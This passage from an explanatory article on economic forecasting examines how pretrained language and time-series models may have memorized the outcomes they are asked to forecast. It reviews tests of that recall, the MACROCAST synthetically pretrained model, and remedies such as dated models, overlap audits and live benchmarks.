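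The gains also depend on which crises the sample contains. For US inflation, the forest's advantage over the stochastic volatility model was larger in 2001–2015, which includes the crash of 2008, than in the calm 1990s. The crash alone does not account for the forest's success, because in Medeiros and colleagues' tests it had the lowest error more often than the three benchmarks in rolling four-year periods. But in the inflation surge of 2020–2022 the stochastic volatility model did better than the forest, and a researcher who looked only at those years would have preferred boosting or a model with no predictors besides past inflation.

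## Pretrained models that may have seen the outcomes

Researchers fitted the models in those comparisons themselves, so they could choose the data each model learned from. The developers of a *pretrained model* train it once on a large collection of data, and users then apply it to new tasks with little or no further fitting.

Economists forecast with two kinds of pretrained model. A *time-series foundation model* is trained on many numerical series from many fields and can then forecast a series that was not in its training data. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, has 120 million parameters, and the smaller Moirai 2 was trained on 27 billion observations. A *large language model* is trained on text. Economists either ask it for a forecast or use it to rate documents, such as central bank statements, and then use the ratings as predictors.

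### Clean inputs and contaminated weights

A forecast from a pretrained model depends on two things:

forecast = f(x, θ),

where x is the data the user supplies and θ is the model's parameters, usually called its *weights*. A vintage test ensures that x contains only what was public at the forecast origin. It has no effect on θ, which reflects everything in the training collection, including text and data from after that date.

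Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, while a model that has also read about the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. The article is legitimate input in both cases. Tasks such as extracting a reported number are usually safe because later events do not change the answer, but judging tone, identifying risks and forecasting are not safe.

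A pretrained model can carry information from after the forecast date in two ways. Its training data may include the outcomes it is later asked to forecast, which is called *temporal contamination*. Training on revised data can also teach it relationships between figures that no forecaster had at the time.

Training data can include later revisions without including later outcomes, and vice versa. Suppose two models forecast from January 2005 onward. The first was trained on today's figures for 1960–2004, which include two decades of later revisions but no later outcomes. The second was trained on the first releases for 1960–2024, which include every outcome through 2024 but no revisions. Archived vintages would fix the first model, but the second needs an earlier training cut-off.

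### What language models recall

The simplest test for contamination is to ask a model for a past figure, giving it only the series name and date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. For GDP growth, they asked for the first published estimate. The table shows the model's mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
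|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

No forecaster comes close to the figures in the first column. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, had an RMSFE of 1.40 points for first releases of GDP growth in the current quarter. GPT-4o's average error for monthly job growth was 0.00 percent from October 2014 to September 2023 and 97 percent after the cut-off.

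The second column covers only 17 months, or about five quarters of GDP, but the break at the cut-off is too large to be chance. GPT-4o also named the correct year for 98 percent of sets of *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines from before its cut-off and 29 percent of those from after it.

Recall is weaker for some models and series. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5. For the 2010s, its root mean squared error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production growth. For the last two series, it captured the business cycle but missed many quarterly swings. Errors were larger for earlier decades, perhaps because less text about them exists, although the economy was also more volatile then.

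Their study also shows how the two leaks combine. They asked the model for the revised value of GDP growth in each quarter from 1980 to 2019 and compared its answers with the published figures. The answers were best described as a weighted average, with a weight of 0.59 on the revised value and 0.41 on the first release. When they asked for the first release, the weights were 0.34 and 0.66. For the first quarter of 2014, which BEA first put at 0.1 percent and later at −2.1 percent, the second set of weights gives

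0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × (−2.1) = −0.65.

A model playing a forecaster in May 2014 would start from a contraction that nobody had yet reported.

Crane and colleagues then looked for leaks from the following quarter. They told the model to use no data from after the quarter it was estimating, and compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus the survey forecast. For 1990–2024, excluding 2020, a positive surprise of 1 point was associated with an estimate for the earlier quarter that was 0.16 points higher, holding recent growth and the survey forecast constant. A regression without those controls showed no relationship, and they call the evidence preliminary.

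Models also confuse release dates. Crane and colleagues asked Claude which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 monthly indicators on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2 percent of days, most of Claude's answers for at least one indicator were months whose figures the agency had not yet published. When they told the model to be less cautious, it chose outdated figures less often but unpublished ones more often.

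GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are old models. Newer ones probably recall at least as much, since larger models generally memorize more.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Many researchers add an instruction to the prompt such as "use only information available in 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asking it whether GDP growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5 percent. Its answers were right for 97.6 percent of the quarters before this artificial cut-off and 98.0 percent of those after it. In the few quarters after its actual training cut-off, it was right 40 percent of the time.

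Telling a model to forecast as if from an earlier date has some effect. Crane and colleagues asked Claude to forecast one quarter ahead as if it were the middle of the previous quarter. Over 1995–2019, its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and often somewhat smaller than the survey panel's. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which such instructions left a gap of 52 percent between simulated and true ignorance. It also reports that no modern model passed the first of the tests that *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) proposes for macroeconomic forecasts.

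Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no set of instructions to ignore later data can show what a model would have forecast without those data, even if the model appears to comply. Accurate forecasts may come from skill or from recalling the outcome, and inaccurate ones may come from a model that isn't using the outcome or from one that can still recall it but is imitating a forecaster of the period. They make the same argument about retraining a model to "forget", because the user can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or suppressed.

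Hiding names and dates is another common remedy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced every name, number, place and date in the transcript of a company's earnings call, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. Masking is likely to be even harder for national statistics, since only one economy's unemployment rate rose from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in one month. A time-series model given unlabeled numbers could in principle recognize such a sequence too.

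### How much recall improves a forecast

A model that can recall an outcome may not use it when forecasting. Arunkumar and colleagues measured both recall and use in language models that read the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes.

They first gave each model only a quarter's date and asked whether the first release of GDP growth was above 2 percent. They scored the answers by the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter received a higher rating than a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024, scored between 0.66 and 0.83.

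Memory does not explain all of that. Arunkumar and colleagues ran the same test on ChronoGPT, a family of models each trained only on text up to the end of a given year. The version ending in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although their outcomes could not have been in its training text. Models can pick up habits of answering that happen to match certain eras. When each date was given to a ChronoGPT version trained only on earlier text, the score was 0.48, and six of the seven newer models did clearly better. Their memory was mostly of which years were strong. Outcomes within a single year were too rarely mixed to tell whether the models also remembered individual quarters.

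For the second step, they turned each model's reading of the latest document into five ratings, such as how restrictive policy was, and added the ratings to a model that estimated current-quarter GDP growth from archived vintages. They made 150 monthly forecasts for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. For the eight models that may have seen the outcomes, the RMSFE ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than for the dated ChronoGPT versions. The smallest gains the test could reliably detect were 8.8 to 13.1 percent.

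It is therefore unclear from this result whether memory helped. The gains also depended on single years. Without 2021, all eight models did worse than the dated versions, but so did the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, which could not have remembered 2021. The underlying GDP model was no better than the average of past growth, so it was poorly suited to measuring small improvements. A model that remembered a GDP figure could also convey little of it through five ratings of a document.

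Asking a model directly for a forecast gives it more room to use outcomes it has memorized. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a San Francisco Fed study, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These were largely inaccurate and out of date, although ChatGPT's forecasts for past dates were about as good as standard benchmarks. One likely reason for the difference is that the model may have memorized the outcomes for past dates but could not have done so for future ones. Another is that a model's knowledge stops at its training cut-off, so a live forecast starts from older information than a forecast for a past date.

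Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici reported that forecasts from PaLM, a Google language model, had smaller squared errors for inflation than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the model's training data covered the forecast period, 2019–2023, which casts doubt on this result.

### MACROCAST

One way to avoid contamination is to pretrain on synthetic data. Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar did this in *MACROCAST*, whose model is less than a hundredth the size of Chronos-2.

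They first trained the model on about ten million simulated series from seven kinds of generator. The series included trends with seasonal cycles, sudden steps, spikes, and processes that return to an average and switch between calm and volatile phases. At each training step, the model received the start of a series and had to forecast the rest. They did this training only once, and it took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

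They then adapted the model to US data separately for every monthly vintage of FRED-MD. A vintage has only a few hundred months, too few to train a neural network, so they used it to create more:

1. They fitted several standard models to the vintage: a factor model, vector autoregressions and a separate autoregression for each series.
2. They used the fitted models to simulate 1,200 artificial panels, each 400 months long.
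3. They made another 900 panels by joining randomly chosen blocks of two to eight years from the vintage itself.
4. They trained the model further on random slices of these panels, with a little added noise.

Each adapted model depends on real data only through the vintage available at its forecast origin. The complete update takes less than 45 minutes, short enough to repeat for every month of the test.

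The test covers 123 series and vintages from August 1999 to December 2024. Carriero and colleagues scored forecasts against the figures published about six months after each target month and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. The table shows each model's RMSFE relative to an autoregression with one lag. The columns for all series and for housing show the median across series.

| Model | All series, 1 month | All series, 12 months | Payrolls, 1 month | Payrolls, 12 months | Housing, 1 month | Housing, 12 months |
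|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.029 | 0.855 | 1.042 | 0.920 | 1.034 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.007 | 0.873 | 1.022 | 0.936 | 1.023 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.003 | 0.807 | 1.009 | 0.912 | 0.792 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.963 | 0.884 | 0.762 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.921 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregressive benchmark for 86 percent of the series one month ahead and about 75 percent a year ahead, though usually by a small margin. Most of its gains came around the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. The benchmark was hard to beat in calm expansions, and in 2022–23 it forecast the federal funds rate better than MACROCAST did.

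The 25 percent gain for payrolls stands out, and it remained significant at all horizons. Some of it probably reflects the benchmark, an autoregression with one lag. That model relies entirely on the newest job growth figure, which BLS has revised least, while every other model in the table can average over several months. The vector autoregression's 14 percent gain one month ahead suggests how much an ordinary model can gain by averaging. However, the vector autoregression's one-month-ahead errors for the federal funds rate were 56 percent larger than the benchmark's, which Carriero and colleagues link to the transformation they applied to make the series stationary.

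### "Entirely" free of leaks

Carriero and colleagues describe MACROCAST as the first time-series foundation model that "rules out both forms of leakage entirely". In a footnote, they mention two departures from a pure real-time test. They took the transformation of each series and the list of series to exclude from choices based on the full revised sample, and they took the generators and their settings from other researchers' recent work.

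The footnote is right that simulated series cannot reveal any actual outcome. But four of the generators were chosen to imitate abrupt changes and other patterns common in macroeconomic data, and someone designing them in 1999 could not have drawn on the crash of 2008. MACROCAST's test is therefore a vintage test like most others. The claim holds for the data and the weights, but it is too strong as it stands because some hindsight remains in the design.

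The method also does not fix the mismatch that real-time-vintage estimation is meant to fix. Carriero and colleagues fit their generators to the newest vintage at each origin, which is end-of-sample estimation. The simulated panels therefore behave mostly like heavily revised data, while the model's newest inputs are first releases. Carriero and colleagues add noise to imitate revisions, but the noise is the same size for old and recent months.

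### What the gap to Chronos-2 shows

One month ahead, MACROCAST's median ratio is only 0.6 percent lower than Chronos-2's. Chronos-2 came out ten months after the test period ended, so its training data may include any of the outcomes. Contamination may have helped Chronos-2 even though it did not beat MACROCAST.

Comparing Chronos-2 with MACROCAST can't isolate the effect of contamination, because the models also differ in size, design and adaptation to US data. Suppose contamination lowered Chronos-2's errors by 2 percent, and adapting to each vintage lowered MACROCAST's by 2.6 percent. MACROCAST's errors would then be about 0.6 percent lower than Chronos-2's, the same gap as if contamination had no effect and adaptation lowered errors by only 0.6 percent.

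If Chronos-2 could reproduce a series' past figures as GPT-4o does, its errors on that series would be close to zero. Its RMSFE for industrial production one month ahead was 1 percent larger than the benchmark's, so it clearly did not recall that series. Using archived vintages may have helped prevent recall, because the recent values the model received differ from the revised ones it may have seen in training.

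The housing forecasts give the most reason to suspect that the models had seen the outcomes. Chronos-2's median gain grows steadily from 12 percent one month ahead to 24 percent a year ahead, and Moirai 2 shows a similar pattern. Forecasting skill usually fades at longer horizons, but a model that had memorized the housing collapse would not lose accuracy this way. The gains could also arise without memorization, because housing construction moves in long swings around an average, which an autoregression with one lag captures badly. MACROCAST gained 8 percent a year ahead without having seen any outcome. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models' advantage in housing may partly reflect their broader training data.

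Similar doubts apply to other tests of foundation models. According to Carriero and colleagues, a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors found that Chronos-2 beat Bayesian vector autoregressions on FRED-MD data, mainly in crises. That pattern would be expected from a flexible model, but also from one whose training data included those crises. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) tests time-series models despite its title, and the same doubt applies because others had pretrained those models on real data.

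Researchers could use MACROCAST to measure the effect with little computation. They could adapt it once to the December 2024 vintage and use that version at every earlier forecast origin. Its size and design would match the original test, so any extra accuracy would come from later outcomes and revisions. A third version, adapted at each origin to the December 2024 vintage with later observations removed, would separate the two because it would include the revisions but not the later outcomes.

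### Remedies and the months they leave

Every remedy for contamination has a drawback, often that it leaves fewer months to score. The table shows the number of monthly US figures available by late 2026. The last column gives the smallest reduction in RMSFE that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, based on the earlier calculation for forecasts one month ahead, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two models' errors. The larger percentages are rough.

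| Remedy | Months to score | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pretraining, as in MACROCAST's test | About 300 | 5% |
| Dated models: ChronoGPT, from 2000 | About 310 | 5% |
| Dated models: DatedGPT, from 2014 | About 145 | 8% |
| Overlap audit | Up to about 300 | 5% at best |
| Scoring after the cut-off: GPT-4o | 37 | 16% |
| Scoring after release: Chronos-2 | 12 | 30% |
| Live test after one year | 12 | 30% |
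| Live test after five years | 60 | 12% |

Synthetic pretraining keeps the whole FRED-MD archive but works only for numerical models, since nobody can simulate the text a language model needs.

For language models, the closest equivalent is a series of models trained on text up to successive dates. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has versions from 2013 to 2024. To forecast in 2015, a researcher uses the version that ends in 2014, which lacks up to a year of text that a forecaster could have read. The models are also small, with 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters, so a poor forecast may reflect limited ability. Arunkumar and colleagues report that, in its developers' tests, ChronoGPT predicted stock returns about as profitably as a much larger model, so small size may matter little for some tasks. They also cite a finding by DatedGPT's developers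 that versions trained on text from the outcome period predicted returns better than versions without it, which is direct evidence that contamination can improve measured performance.

*Scoring only after the cut-off* works with any model but leaves little data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months. If a model gave the correct direction of a series 70 percent of the time before the cut-off through memory, and 60 percent afterwards through skill, the second figure would have a standard error of 12 points, too large to distinguish the two. They therefore reject the common practice of reporting results for the training period and using a few later months as a check. A later sample that is large enough should be the main result, and one that is too small cannot show that the earlier result is unaffected by memory. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a benchmark of labor market predictions,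 relies on months at or after the cut-offs of its two language models and accepts the resulting low statistical power.

The cut-off can be uncertain. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors roughly doubled in the year before its stated cut-off, probably because less had been written about those months. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from Federal Reserve documents. The newest document they found dated from November 2022, a year before the stated cut-off. A stated cut-off that is too early is more dangerous than one that is too late. Later facts can enter when developers refine a model with human feedback, so it is safer to start scoring after the release date. A model that can search the web has no effective cut-off unless the researcher turns search off.

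*Overlap audits* are attempts to establish which outcomes a model saw. Ahmed proposes recording the exact version of the model, its training cut-off and any evidence about its training data, and labelling the overlap "unknown" if that evidence is missing. He has not yet run his planned comparison with Chronos-2. A list of data sets is weak evidence, because the same series can appear under another name. Even a model that never saw US payrolls may have seen industrial production or state employment, which fell in the same months of 2008.

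Audits can also test the model directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, ask a model whether an outcome was up or down and use the answer to estimate how likely the model is to recall the outcome. They then use a regression to test whether the model's forecasts predict outcomes better where recall is more likely. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing a model's recall with that of dated models, since some apparent recall comes from guessing. They found that another popular method, which scores how familiar a text is to the model, mainly identified the era and type of document. All these tests are better evidence when they find memory than when they don't, because a different question might still reveal memory that a test missed.

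Live tests remove the problem. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, which collects language models' estimates of US indicators before their release. A year of such forecasts for one series provides very little evidence, but scoring many series at once helps. With the correlations assumed earlier, averaging over 100 series cuts the standard error by 54 percent, so three years of forecasts could be enough to detect a gain as small as about 7 percent, instead of 16.

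Other benchmarks get more data by asking many questions about events that have not yet happened. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* lists several, including ForecastBench, which uses open prediction-market questions, and FutureX, which covers 25 general categories. It also cites a 2024 study by Halawi and co-authors in which combined forecasts from language models that could look up information were nearly as accurate as human forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A good score on such general questions doesn't establish skill with GDP or payrolls. Developers replace their models so often that five years of monthly data would mostly come from models no longer in use.
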